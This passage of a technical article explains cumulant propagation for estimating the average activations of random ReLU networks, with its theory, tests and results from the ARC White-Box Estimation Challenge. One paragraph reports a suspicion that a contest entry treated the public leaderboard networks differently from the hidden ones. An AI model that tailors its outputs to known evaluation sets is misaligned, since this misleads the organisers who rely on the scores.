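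In the last layer of an eight-layer network, the pre-activations have c = 0.81. Their means over inputs have a standard deviation of 1.27 across neurons, and each pre-activation varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.62. With these numbers, the formula for the average of ReLU over a Gaussian predicts that a quarter of the neurons have average activations below 0.02, half below 0.25 and a quarter above 0.88. The five averages quoted earlier from the Hugging Face data are compatible with this, although only one or two neurons in a hundred should reach the largest of them, 2.780.

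As c rises with depth, to 0.929 after 16 layers and 0.975 after 32, sampling error also falls. Mean-field theory treats M as a random number, and only the weights determine which neuron has which value.

### What an untrained classifier predicts

For example, *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) averages each output of a classifier over a dataset with the weights fixed, and finds that an untrained network may assign most inputs to a single class. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues measure this tendency by comparing how far the outputs' averages lie from zero with how much the outputs vary over inputs. In the notation used here, the ratio of the two variances is c/(1 − c). They also report that a 2026 paper by Bassi and colleagues formally connects biased initial predictions to the growing correlation between signals.

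For two classes, the formula for z_a implies that a network assigns a share

Φ(√(c/(1 − c)) M)

of its inputs to the first class, where Φ is again the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below its argument. The average over networks is one half at every depth. At c = 0.5, which a ReLU network reaches after about two layers, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 32 layers, about 71% of networks assign more than 99% of their inputs to one class. The ensemble average of one half is then a poor description of almost every network.

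Francazi and colleagues note that the class a network favours varies at random with its weights. They find that normalisation after the activation function keeps the two shares close to one half, for both Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-10 images. Normalisation before ReLU preserves or increases the bias. In a chaotic tanh network without biases, the correlation between different inputs approaches zero, so the network has the opposite tendency to a deep ReLU network. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) argues that the preference for one output disappears in this case.

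### Why more accurate ensemble averages do not help

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, gives an equally likely network. An ensemble average is therefore the same for every neuron in the layer. Including all powers of L/n does not change this, so it does not remove the large error of the uniform guess.

A fixed-weight prediction also needs the third cumulants of the pre-activations, because they describe the largest departure from a Gaussian. In the ensemble, these cumulants are exactly zero. Flipping the signs of all the weights into a neuron flips the sign of its pre-activation, and the flipped weights are equally likely, so positive and negative third cumulants cancel. Hanin proves that all odd cumulants vanish in this way.

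They do not vanish for a given set of weights. A second-layer pre-activation is the sum of the first-layer activations hⱼ multiplied by weights Wᵢⱼ, so its third cumulant over inputs is

κ₃(zᵢ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ³ κ₃(hⱼ) + terms that combine different neurons.

ReLU skews a Gaussian to the right, so every κ₃(hⱼ) is positive, with a value close to 0.92. The cubed weights have random signs, so the first sum is positive for some neurons and negative for others. Its typical size is about 10/n, or 0.04 at width 256, and the remaining terms are also of order 1/n.

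For a neuron with a mean pre-activation of 0.80, a third cumulant of 0.04 changes the average activation by about 0.001. Sampling would need roughly half a million inputs to get the error that low, so a method that competes with large sampling runs cannot ignore the third cumulant. The effect matters more in deeper networks. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a competition entry for networks of width 1,024 and depth 16. Setting each neuron's third cumulant to zero in the last layer alone made the mean squared error ten times larger.

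Ensemble theory can predict the typical size of such quantities. The average of a neuron's squared mean can be computed from two independent inputs, and that of its squared third cumulant from up to six. But squaring removes the sign, so these averages do not show whether a particular neuron's activation is higher or lower than the Gaussian formula predicts. Likewise, the covariance between two neurons is typically of order 1/√n for fixed weights, but its sign depends on the weights and its ensemble average is zero.

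Wu and colleagues observe that the theory of wide random networks deals almost exclusively with fixed inputs and random weights. 504aldo, a contestant, found much the same after searching about 25 papers for usable methods. The finite-width papers averaged over the weights, and the papers that kept the weights fixed went no further than covariances. The search was not a systematic review, but the sign argument explains why the finite-width papers could not provide the missing third cumulants.

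The ratio L/n probably matters for fixed-weight predictions too. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's mean squared error, relative to the variance over inputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks.

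## How can each neuron's average be computed from one set of weights?

Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the Gaussian input, which are known exactly, and updates them layer by layer until it reaches the output. Each layer first multiplies by the weight matrix, which changes the cumulants by a simple exact rule. It then applies ReLU, which mixes cumulants of all orders, so the method has to approximate this step. The method's accuracy depends on K, the highest order of cumulant it keeps.

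### From moment matching to cumulant propagation

The simplest versions are much older than the name. Wu and colleagues trace them to Frey and Hinton, who in 1999 gave formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other functions of a Gaussian. In 2018, Gast and Roth passed means and variances through whole networks but ignored the covariances between neurons. Wright, Nakahira and Moura added the covariances in 2024. The aim of this line of work was to find how uncertainty about an input affects a network's output. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues explained how to include higher cumulants, although their implementation stopped at covariances.

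Christiano and colleagues came to the method from a different question, how to estimate a quantity that nobody can calculate exactly. Their algorithm goes through a circuit of additions and multiplications in order, computing the cumulants that involve each new value from those it already has. It treats any cumulant it has not tracked as zero. This is the "presumption of independence" of the paper's title, since a cumulant that links independent quantities is always zero. The user can choose which combinations of values to track, which may cut the running time from exponential to polynomial. Christiano and colleagues offered the algorithm mainly as an example of what a heuristic argument could look like.

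The Alignment Research Center describes the 2026 algorithm as a version of the 2022 one with several new details. It found these details only after it made beating random sampling its research goal, and the method does not beat sampling without them.

### Means only

With K = 1, the algorithm tracks the mean activation mᵢ of every neuron and a single number s², the variance of an activation averaged over the layer. The input has mᵢ = 0 and s² = 1. The weight matrix turns these into a mean and a variance for each pre-activation:

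μᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ mⱼ, σᵢ² = s² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

The algorithm then treats the pre-activation as Gaussian. Let α = μ/σ, and let g be the bell curve (because φ now stands for the nonlinear function). The earlier formula for the mean after ReLU is then μ Φ(α) + σ g(α), and the mean square is

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²) Φ(α) + μσ g(α).

The first formula gives the new mᵢ. Subtracting mᵢ² from the second gives the neuron's variance, and averaging the variances over the layer gives the new s².

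In the first layer this reproduces the exact answer based on the norm of each row of weights. In later layers it ignores all dependence between neurons. The calculation takes about 4n² floating-point operations per layer, roughly as many as running two inputs through the network.

### Means and covariances

With K = 2, the algorithm replaces s² with the full n × n covariance matrix C of the activations. The weight matrix gives the pre-activations the covariance matrix

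Σ = W C Wᵀ,

and the variances σᵢ² are its diagonal entries. The formulas for the mean and mean square after ReLU stay the same. The only new ingredient is the covariance between two different neurons after ReLU, for which the algorithm uses

Cᵢⱼ ≈ Φ(αᵢ) Φ(αⱼ) Σᵢⱼ.

The factor Φ(αᵢ) is the probability that neuron i is active. It is also the average slope of the neuron's ReLU, so the formula replaces each ReLU with a straight line of that slope.

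This is only the first term of a series. For two neurons with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 1/16, which is typical at width 256, the first term is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003. Kuang and Lin calculated these covariances exactly in a 2026 paper. According to the error analysis by Wu and colleagues, using the exact covariances would hardly improve accuracy in wide random networks, because the neglected terms shrink faster with width than the method's other errors.

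### Third cumulants

The Gaussian formula for the mean needs a correction when the pre-activation is lopsided. To derive it, one expands ReLU in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to averages over a Gaussian. The coefficients of this expansion have a simple meaning. If a₀ is the Gaussian formula for the mean activation, then the kth coefficient aₖ is its kth derivative with respect to μ:

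- a₁ = Φ(α)
- a₂ = g(α)/σ
- a₃ = −α g(α)/σ²

The expansion gives the mean activation as a sum over the higher cumulants of the pre-activation,

E[ReLU(z)] ≈ a₀ + κ₃ a₃/6 + κ₄ a₄/24 + …

Means and variances do not appear as separate corrections, because the coefficients already include their full effect. A positive third cumulant lowers the average activation when μ is positive and raises it when μ is negative.

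To use the correction, the algorithm has to know κ₃ for every neuron, and this depends on third cumulants between different neurons in the layer before. The weight matrix acts on them by

κ₃(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼ_b Wₖ_c κ₃(hₐ, h_b, h_c),

where the sum runs over all a, b and c. With K = 3 the algorithm therefore follows a table of n × n × n numbers, called a third-order tensor. After ReLU, the third cumulant of three different neurons is, to leading order,

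κ₃(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ) ≈ a₁ᵢ a₁ⱼ a₁ₖ κ₃(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) + a₁ᵢ a₂ⱼ a₁ₖ Σᵢⱼ Σⱼₖ + two similar terms,

where aₖᵢ is the kth coefficient for neuron i. The first term passes on the lopsidedness from earlier layers. The others are new, and they arise because ReLU is curved. Even if the pre-activations were exactly Gaussian, neurons i and k would each be correlated with neuron j, and bending j's values turns the two correlations into a three-way dependence.

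Wu and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for every order. Each term corresponds to a connected diagram in which cumulants link the neurons involved. The diagrams exclude the means and variances of single neurons because the Hermite coefficients already account for them.

### A neuron worked by hand

The following small example shows the size of the correction. Suppose that three first-layer neurons have pre-activations that are independent standard Gaussians, and that a second-layer neuron combines their activations as

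z = (2/3)h₁ + (2/3)h₂ − (1/3)h₃.

Each activation has mean 0.3989, variance 0.3408 and third cumulant 0.3265. The inputs are independent, so each cumulant of z is a sum with one term per input, in which the weight has the same power as the order of the cumulant:

- mean: (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3) × 0.3989 = 0.3989
- variance: (4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) × 0.3408 = 0.3408, so σ = 0.5838
- third cumulant: (8/27 + 8/27 − 1/27) × 0.3265 = 0.1814

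This gives α = 0.6833, g(α) = 0.3159 and Φ(α) = 0.7528. The Gaussian estimate is

0.3989 × 0.7528 + 0.5838 × 0.3159 = 0.4847,

and the third-cumulant correction is

−0.1814 × 0.6833 × 0.3159/(6 × 0.3408) = −0.0191.

The corrected estimate is 0.4656.

With so few inputs, the true mean can also be computed exactly. ReLU changes z only when z is negative, so the true mean is 0.3989 plus the average amount by which z falls below zero. z can be negative only when the third neuron is active. Inputs with the first two neurons both off contribute 0.0332 to this average, those with exactly one on contribute 0.0157, and those with both on contribute 0.0016. The true mean is therefore 0.4495.

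| Estimate | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.4847 | 0.0352 |
| With third cumulant | 0.4656 | 0.0161 |
| True mean | 0.4495 | 0 |

The correction removes more than half of the error. Adding the fourth-cumulant term brings the estimate only to 0.4616. For one input in eight, all three first-layer neurons are off and z is exactly zero. This creates a spike in the distribution of z that a few cumulants cannot describe well. In a layer of 256 neurons, the pre-activation is far closer to a Gaussian, so the corrections and the remaining errors are much smaller.

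### Two details that the method depends on

The series for the covariance of two neurons fails when the two neurons are the same. Each term contains a higher power of the correlation than the last, and the correlation is about 1/√n for two different neurons but exactly 1 for a neuron with itself. For a standard Gaussian, the first term gives a variance after ReLU of 0.25, while the true value is 0.341, an error of 27% at any width.

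Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by expanding powers of ReLU as well as ReLU itself. For example, the variance follows from the average of ReLU(z)², which has an exact formula that the algorithm for K = 2 already uses. Higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once also require expanding powers of ReLU. Wu and colleagues call the cumulants of these powers "power cumulants".

The second detail is that when K is odd, the algorithm also keeps one number to summarize the cumulants of order K + 1. With K = 1, for example, it tracks no covariances but still needs variances, so it keeps their average s² and treats the covariance matrix as s² times the identity. With K = 3, it keeps the sum of κ₄(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ, hⱼ) over all pairs of neurons. These paired cumulants tend to have the same sign, so they add up when the next layer combines them, whereas cumulants of four different neurons largely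 cancel.

One number is enough because Gaussian weights have no preferred direction. The next weight matrix mixes all neurons evenly, so the total matters more than how it is distributed among them. An "augmented" version of the algorithm keeps more of the tensor of order K + 1, which makes it more accurate but requires more computation.

### Keeping the tensor in factored form

At width 256, the third-order tensor has about 16.8 million entries. Multiplying it by the weight matrix along each of its three dimensions takes on the order of n⁴ operations, which is most of the algorithm's computation for K = 3.

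The tensor has a structure that makes this step cheaper. Each of the new terms that ReLU creates is a product of two covariances that share a neuron, such as ΣᵢⱼΣⱼₖ. The algorithm can write such terms as a sum of products of three vectors,

T(i, j, k) = Σₘ A(i, m) B(j, m) C(k, m),

averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. Here A, B and C are matrices with n rows, and each column m contributes one product. (C is no longer the covariance matrix.) For the term above, A holds the entries of Σ times the coefficients for neuron i, B is diagonal and C holds the entries of Σ times the coefficients for neuron k, so n columns are enough.

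Multiplying the whole tensor by the weights then requires only the products WA, WB and WC, so the algorithm never writes out the n × n × n table. The answer is exactly the same, and the number of operations grows as n³ instead of n⁴.

The drawback is that each layer adds 6n columns to the list and keeps all the earlier ones, so the list has 6nl columns after l layers. The amount of computation therefore grows as the square of the depth in the factored version, but only in proportion to the depth in the unfactored one. Wu and colleagues' formulas for the amount of computation imply that, at width 256 and K = 3, factoring saves work up to about 27 layers.

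The next table gives the amount of computation each order requires for a network with L hidden layers. The last two columns are for a network of width 256 with four hidden layers and include the two largest terms of each formula.

| K | Tensor | Leading cost | FLOPs | Random inputs for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4n²L | 1.1 million | 2 |
| 2 | None | 7n³L | 480 million | 730 |
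| 3 | Full | (7/3)n⁴L | 57 billion | 87,000 |
| 3 | Factored | 30n³L² | 11 billion | 16,000 |
| 4 | Full | (5/4)n⁵L | 9.3 trillion | 14 million |
| 4 | Factored | 24n⁴L² | 2.1 trillion | 3.2 million |

The last column gives the standard that each order has to meet. For example, the factored method with K = 3 beats sampling only if its mean squared error is below 1/16,000 of the variance over inputs.

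### The guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in a running time of order

n/ε²,

while Monte Carlo sampling needs a running time of order n²/ε². The method is thus faster by a factor of the width. The theorem has several conditions:

- The depth is fixed while the width goes to infinity.
- The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the error is an average over them.
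- The squared error ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The activation functions are polynomials.

At width 256, sampling needs about 65,000 inputs to reach a squared error of 1/n², so the method's advantage applies to fairly precise estimates. For larger errors, Wu and colleagues prove only that it matches sampling up to a constant factor.

The mean squared error with order K is proportional to 1/nᴷ, so for a target ε one chooses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². From K = 3 on, the factored algorithm takes about nᴷ operations. If ε² equals 1/nᴷ, sampling would take about nᴷ⁺², which is n² times as many. If ε² is just below 1/nᴷ⁻¹, order K − 1 narrowly misses the target, so the algorithm has to use order K and its advantage falls to a factor of n, the worst case, which is the one the theorem states.

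### Why the error shrinks with width

The proof depends on the size of the cumulants that the algorithm leaves out. Covariances illustrate how a cumulant's size can depend on the width n. The covariance between pre-activations i and j is a sum of terms Wᵢₐ Cₐ_b Wⱼ_b. If i and j are the same neuron, the terms with a = b are all positive, and n terms of size 1/n add up to a variance that does not shrink with width. If i and j differ, the terms have random signs, and the mean square of their sum is (2/n)² times the sum of all squared entries of C. That matrix has n variances of order 1 and about n² covariances whose squares are of order 1/n, so its squared entries sum to order n, and the mean square covariance between pre-activations is of order 1/n.

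The same calculation for third cumulants gives (2/n)³ times the sum of the squares of all n³ entries of the tensor. The central lemma of the proof implies that this sum, too, grows only in proportion to n, so the mean square of a third cumulant is of order 1/n². In general, cumulants of order r have a mean square of order 1/nʳ⁻¹, but those in which every neuron appears an even number of times have a larger one, of order 1/nʳ⁻². This exception is the reason for tracking the extra number when K is odd.

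At order K, everything the algorithm discards has a mean square of order 1/nᴷ or less. Wu and colleagues show by induction that an error of this order keeps that order in the next layer. The next weight matrix is independent of the errors made so far, so it acts on them as it does on the cumulants. Each layer may still multiply the error by a constant, so the theorem assumes a fixed depth.

The step from polynomials to ReLU remains unproved, so the evidence that the method works for the networks people actually use is experimental. A polynomial has a Hermite series with finitely many terms, but ReLU has an infinite one. Wu and colleagues expect the series for cumulants to diverge at any fixed width, but they think a fixed number of its terms becomes accurate as the width grows, as happens with many series in physics and statistics. They set out conditions sufficient for a proof but did not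 show that ReLU meets them. One difficulty is that some of ReLU's Hermite coefficients become infinite as the variance of the pre-activation approaches zero.

### Tests on random ReLU networks

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and used five random networks for each setting. They estimated the true averages by sampling 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs.

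At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. For the same amount of computation, the factored versions' squared error was about 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. In some cases the method matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the factored versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

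Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than chance would, was a stronger baseline. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so it closed only a small part of the gap in the shallower networks.

The operation counts assume an efficient implementation that Wu and colleagues had not written. A cumulant does not depend on the order of its neurons, so the full tensor stores the same number several times. Their program computes all the copies, but they subtract the duplicate work from the operation count.

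In wide ReLU networks with four hidden layers, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theorem predicts for polynomials. At small widths, increasing K sometimes made the estimate worse. This is typical of a diverging series, whose later terms stop shrinking if the expansion parameter is too large.

Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithm without the power cumulants and the extra number for odd K. The error of this reduced version did not fall with width, and it could no longer compete with sampling. The method's success in wide networks therefore depends on these two details. The reduced version lacks only the extra number when K = 1, only the power cumulants when K is even, and both when K = 3, so the first two cases test each detail separately.

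Results were similar for GELU and tanh. The tanh networks had random biases, because without them every average would be zero by symmetry. Unlike ReLU, these functions have no simple exact Hermite coefficients, so the program calculates the coefficients by evaluating each function at 100 fixed points. Wu and colleagues concede that this step is arguably a form of sampling, although it involves only one variable and does not run the network.

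### Rare events

The advantage over sampling was larger for events that few inputs cause. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its pre-activation exceeds 3. The test used 205 random networks of width 256, with three ReLU layers before the threshold.

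Sampling does badly here because it can only count events that occur in the sample. With N inputs and an event of probability p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), which reaches 100% at p = 1/N. Below that probability, guessing zero is more accurate.

Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695. It remained better than every alternative until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

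One alternative used the samples only to estimate the mean and variance of each final pre-activation, then calculated the probability from a Gaussian. Another also estimated the third cumulant from the samples and was more accurate. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than both. Third cumulants therefore improve the estimate, and for a similar amount of computation, they are more accurate when computed from the weights than when estimated from samples.

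The third cumulant matters much more in the tail than it does for a typical ReLU average. If the threshold lies four standard deviations above the mean and the third cumulant, divided by σ³, is 0.1, the Gaussian probability is 0.000032 and the correction adds another 0.000033, which roughly doubles the estimate. The same third cumulant changes the average of a ReLU neuron with μ = σ by only 0.4%. Further out in the tail, the correction becomes larger than the Gaussian estimate. A series cut off after a few terms is then unreliable, which probably explains why no method did significantly better than guessing zero for the smallest probabilities.

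### Training a network on the estimate

Every step of the algorithm is differentiable, so one can calculate how the estimate would change if the weights changed slightly. Gradient descent can therefore use the estimate in place of an error measured on sampled inputs. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network, and they call the result mechanistic distillation.

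The teacher was a random ReLU network of width 16 with four hidden layers. The student had the same depth, inputs and outputs, but only 8 neurons in each hidden layer. The loss was the mean squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Wu and colleagues combined the teacher and student into a single network that receives the same input twice, so that they could obtain the covariance between the two. They ran cumulant propagation with K = 2 on this network. For comparison, they trained the student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about the same amount of compute. Each method took 256 steps with a tuned learning rate.

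The student learned under both methods, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the guarantee no longer applies once training begins, because the student's weights are then no longer random. The other is that cumulant propagation makes a systematic error that may push in the same direction at every step, whereas errors from random samples vary between steps and partly cancel. The experiment shows that a network can be trained on such an estimate, but the networks were tiny and the task was artificial. For networks that have been trained further, the Alignment Research Center expects the algorithm to need additional "advice" about which higher cumulants to track.

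### Depth and running time

Sampling error, measured relative to the variance over inputs, does not grow with depth. Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate in deeper networks because each layer adds approximation errors to those from earlier layers. In the experiments at width 256, its squared error grew roughly as Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. This is consistent with the conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth at K = 3 therefore multiplies the squared error by about eight. It also multiplies the compute needed for the factored version by up to four, but only doubles the compute needed for sampling.

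These rates roughly account for the experimental results. Suppose that the squared error at K = 3 is exactly (L/n)³ times the variance over inputs. For width 256, the table compares the number of samples needed to match this accuracy with the number that would take the same amount of computation.

| Hidden layers | Samples for the same accuracy | Samples for the same cost | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
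| 2 | 2.1 million | 8,400 | 250 |
| 4 | 260,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
| 8 | 33,000 | 32,000 | 1 |

The true constant is unknown, so only the trend is meaningful. The advantage falls by a factor of about 16 each time the depth doubles, so there may be little or none left in networks with 16 or 32 layers. By the theorem, a large enough width would restore the advantage at any fixed depth. Wu and colleagues believe that a method without sampling could avoid the loss of accuracy with depth, but leave this as an open problem. It is also unknown whether such a method can match sampling in a network of fixed width when the required error becomes very small.

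Cumulant propagation compares less favourably with sampling in running time than in number of operations. On Nvidia B200 graphics processors, it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but in deeper networks it was often slower at the same accuracy. Most of its running time went on a small share of the operations, which the program carries out inefficiently in plain Python. Sampling consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform very fast. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to bring the running times closer to the operation counts, especially at large widths.

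## Which method wins when the network is deep?

As a random network gets deeper, cumulant propagation becomes less accurate, while sampling becomes more accurate because activations vary less across inputs. In a very wide random ReLU network, the variance of an activation over inputs falls from 0.166 after 8 layers to 0.025 after 32. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 competition from AIcrowd and the Alignment Research Center, compared the two approaches on networks of three shapes under a fixed compute limit.

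### How the competition works

An entry is a program that estimates a network's average activations from its weights, using any method, including sampling. A software library counts its FLOPs, so faster hardware gives no advantage. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the shapes and budgets below. The last two rows follow from the 2n²L FLOPs needed per input.

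| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × depth | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| L/n | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Budget per network (FLOPs) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2⁴¹ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Cost per input (FLOPs) | 1.05 million | 4.19 million | 33.6 million |
| Inputs the budget buys | 64,850 | 64,850 | 65,536 |

The score of an entry on one network is

score = (mean squared error in the last layer) × max(0.1, C/B),

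where C is the compute it used and B the budget. Lower is better. The first version of the rules, in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, had a floor of 0.5 in place of 0.1. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, gives the floor of 0.1 for Phase 1. In that phase C also included a charge for running time outside the counting library, and in Phase 2 such computation is forbidden.

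For plain sampling, the score stays the same whether an entry uses the whole compute budget or a tenth of it, because halving the number of inputs doubles the error but halves the compute. A sampler can therefore improve its score only by lowering the variance or the compute per input. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, it is scored there as if it had predicted all zeros. The neurons' averages have a mean square near 1, so one such failure among 50 networks adds about 0.02 to the final score, which is about 30,000 times plain sampling's score.

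The results so far are provisional, and the final ranking will use new networks. The public leaderboard uses 50 networks, and AIcrowd also runs each entry on 50 hidden ones. A contestant pointed out in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one entry used the same number of FLOPs on every hidden network but varying numbers on the public ones, which suggests that it treated the public networks specially. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when it opened Phase 2, and no final results for either phase had appeared by early October 2026. The Phase 2 deadline is 17 October, and the winners will be announced on 15 November, according to a contestant's forum post.

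Most public information about the methods comes from the contestants' own reports, and language models wrote much of the code and text. 504aldo says Claude generated all of the entry's code, and Pepper's report lists Claude Opus 5 as an author. The Alignment Research Center encouraged this, partly to learn how far language models can get on a well-defined research problem. Several reports include code and data, but none appears to have been peer reviewed, so the official scores are more reliable than the reports' explanations.

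### What the budget buys in samples

Mean-field theory gives a rough prediction for plain sampling, which is the variance over inputs divided by the number of inputs:

- 256 × 32: 0.025/64,850 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁷
- 1,024 × 16: 0.071/65,536 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

This arithmetic is informal and not from a published source. The reported errors are 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the first shape, from the competition's sampling reference, and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the second, according to 504aldo. The prediction is close at width 1,024 but too low by a factor of 1.7 at width 256.

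The sampling law holds in both cases. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of contestants' reports, cites a measured variance of 0.0405 for the 256 × 32 networks. Dividing this by 64,850 gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, within 4% of the reported error. The discrepancy therefore comes from the infinite-width variance of 0.025, which is too low for these networks.

Finite width probably explains the difference. In an infinitely wide network all inputs produce signals of the same size, but at width 256 some inputs produce larger signals than others. This variation remains in deep networks because ReLU layers make the directions of signals converge but don't change the ratio of sizes between two signals that already point the same way. A rough calculation to first order in 1/n gives an extra variance of 0.03 for 256 × 32, where the observed excess is about 0.016, and 0.007 for 1,024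 × 16, where it is about 0.008.

### Why cumulant estimates drift over 32 layers

Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tested covariance propagation (K = 2) on 40 networks from Phase 1. The mean squared error was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, almost a hundred times that of full-budget sampling. But covariance propagation takes only about as much compute as running 500 random inputs, and sampling with 500 inputs would give an error of 8 × 10⁻⁵. With equal compute, the two methods are therefore about equally accurate.

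Henry measured the error that a single layer adds by giving that layer the true means and covariances of its inputs. For the last layer, this error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about one fiftieth of the error of the full calculation, so nearly all of the final error comes from earlier layers.

A short calculation shows why later layers do so little to remove it. Suppose that each neuron's mean pre-activation has a small independent error. ReLU multiplies this error by Φ(α), the probability that the neuron is active, and the next weight matrix doubles its mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square error by twice the average of Φ(α)², which equals the slope of the correlation map,

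f'(c) = (π − arccos c)/π.

This factor is 0.5 at c = 0 and 0.93 at c = 0.975, so the first layers halve an error and the last ones barely reduce it.

An error of scale does not shrink from layer to layer, because doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. The first version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that covariance propagation overestimates the final averages by nearly 1%. Multiplying all the estimates by 0.992 cut the mean squared error about threefold. An error of 0.8% in every average corresponds to a mean squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so this overestimate accounts for a large part of the total. Nobody has derived the factor of 0.992 from the theory.

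Making each layer's calculation more accurate can make the final estimate worse, because some of the errors cancel. When Henry replaced the estimated means with the true ones in every layer, the final error fell from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Replacing only the covariances with their true values raised it to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, because the covariance errors had been offsetting part of the error in the means. Corrections based on the true third and fourth cumulants made each single step far more accurate but also made the full calculation worse.

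To address this, Henry fitted the corrections on the calculation's own inaccurate intermediate values, so that each correction accounts for earlier errors. A run of 4,096 random inputs supplied the cumulants that these corrections need. This entry had an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the error without corrections but still nine times that of full-budget sampling.

Third cumulants also lost most of their advantage with depth. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contestant hyojun_kwon found that the Alignment Research Center's program for K = 3 was 46 times more accurate at depth 4 but only 1.3 times more accurate at depth 32, where it was also unstable. As the depth doubled from 4 to 8, 16 and 32, its error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, while the rule that the squared error grows as Lᴷ predicts a factor of 8 each time. With K = 4, the program ran out of memory on a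 machine with 122 GB.

The factored method with K = 3 also needs almost twice the budget for a 256 × 32 network, about 5.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs by the formula of Wu and colleagues. Pepper tried to save compute by tracking only an n × n part of the third cumulants and learning the rest. The program trained on 499,000 random networks, used no sampling, and had an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A related version reached 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ when given the true means and covariances in every layer. That would beat sampling by a factor of 4.7 for the same amount of arithmetic, but sampling with the full budget is still slightly more accurate. Pepper's answer to the competition's question is that one cannot yet predict average activations better than by running the network many times.

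### Choosing directions instead of drawing them

Sampling has a special advantage in these networks. Write the input as X = ru, where r is its length and u its direction. For Gaussian inputs the two are independent, and for a ReLU network without biases h(ru) = r h(u), so

E[h(X)] = E[r] E[h(u)], with E[r] = √2 Γ((n + 1)/2)/Γ(n/2).

At width 256, the average input length is 15.98. Using the exact average leaves only an average over directions to estimate. This alone reduces the variance only slightly, because variation in length contributes about 0.002 of the total 0.0405. But it lets a program replace random inputs with a fixed set of inputs that have the same length and well-spread directions.

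A simple step in this direction is to pair each input with its opposite. The correlation map predicts that this helps little in a deep network. Opposite inputs become alike only one layer later than unrelated ones, so after 32 layers their activations should have a correlation over inputs of about −0.05, which lowers the variance by about 5%. *A technique census of Phase 1* measured correlations between −0.03 and −0.05.

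For a larger set of directions u₁, …, u_N, let F be the correlation map applied L times. In a very wide network, the expected squared error of the plain average over these directions is

(average of F(u_a · u_b) over all pairs a, b) − (average of F over random pairs).

The pairs include each direction with itself, for which F = 1. Random directions give the usual (1 − F̄)/N, where F̄ is the average of F over random pairs. Other directions do better only if their outputs are less alike, on average, than those of random directions.

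The most successful published sets come from the Kerdock error-correcting code. Its 128 bases each contain 256 mutually perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different bases have an inner product of exactly 1/16 or −1/16. Bases with this property are called mutually unbiased. Adding the coordinate axes as a 129th basis and including the opposite of every direction gives 66,048 directions. They form a spherical 5-design, which means that any polynomial of degree up to 5 has the same average over these directions as over the whole sphere.

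Two contestants proved that such a set is hard to improve on, as jamesrahenry reports. ely2sh's theorem says that among sets made of complete bases and their opposites, the expected error is lowest when all the bases are mutually unbiased. Kellen Heraty's says that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can have an error more than about 0.02% below that of the Kerdock set. Both results are for infinitely wide networks and average over their random weights.

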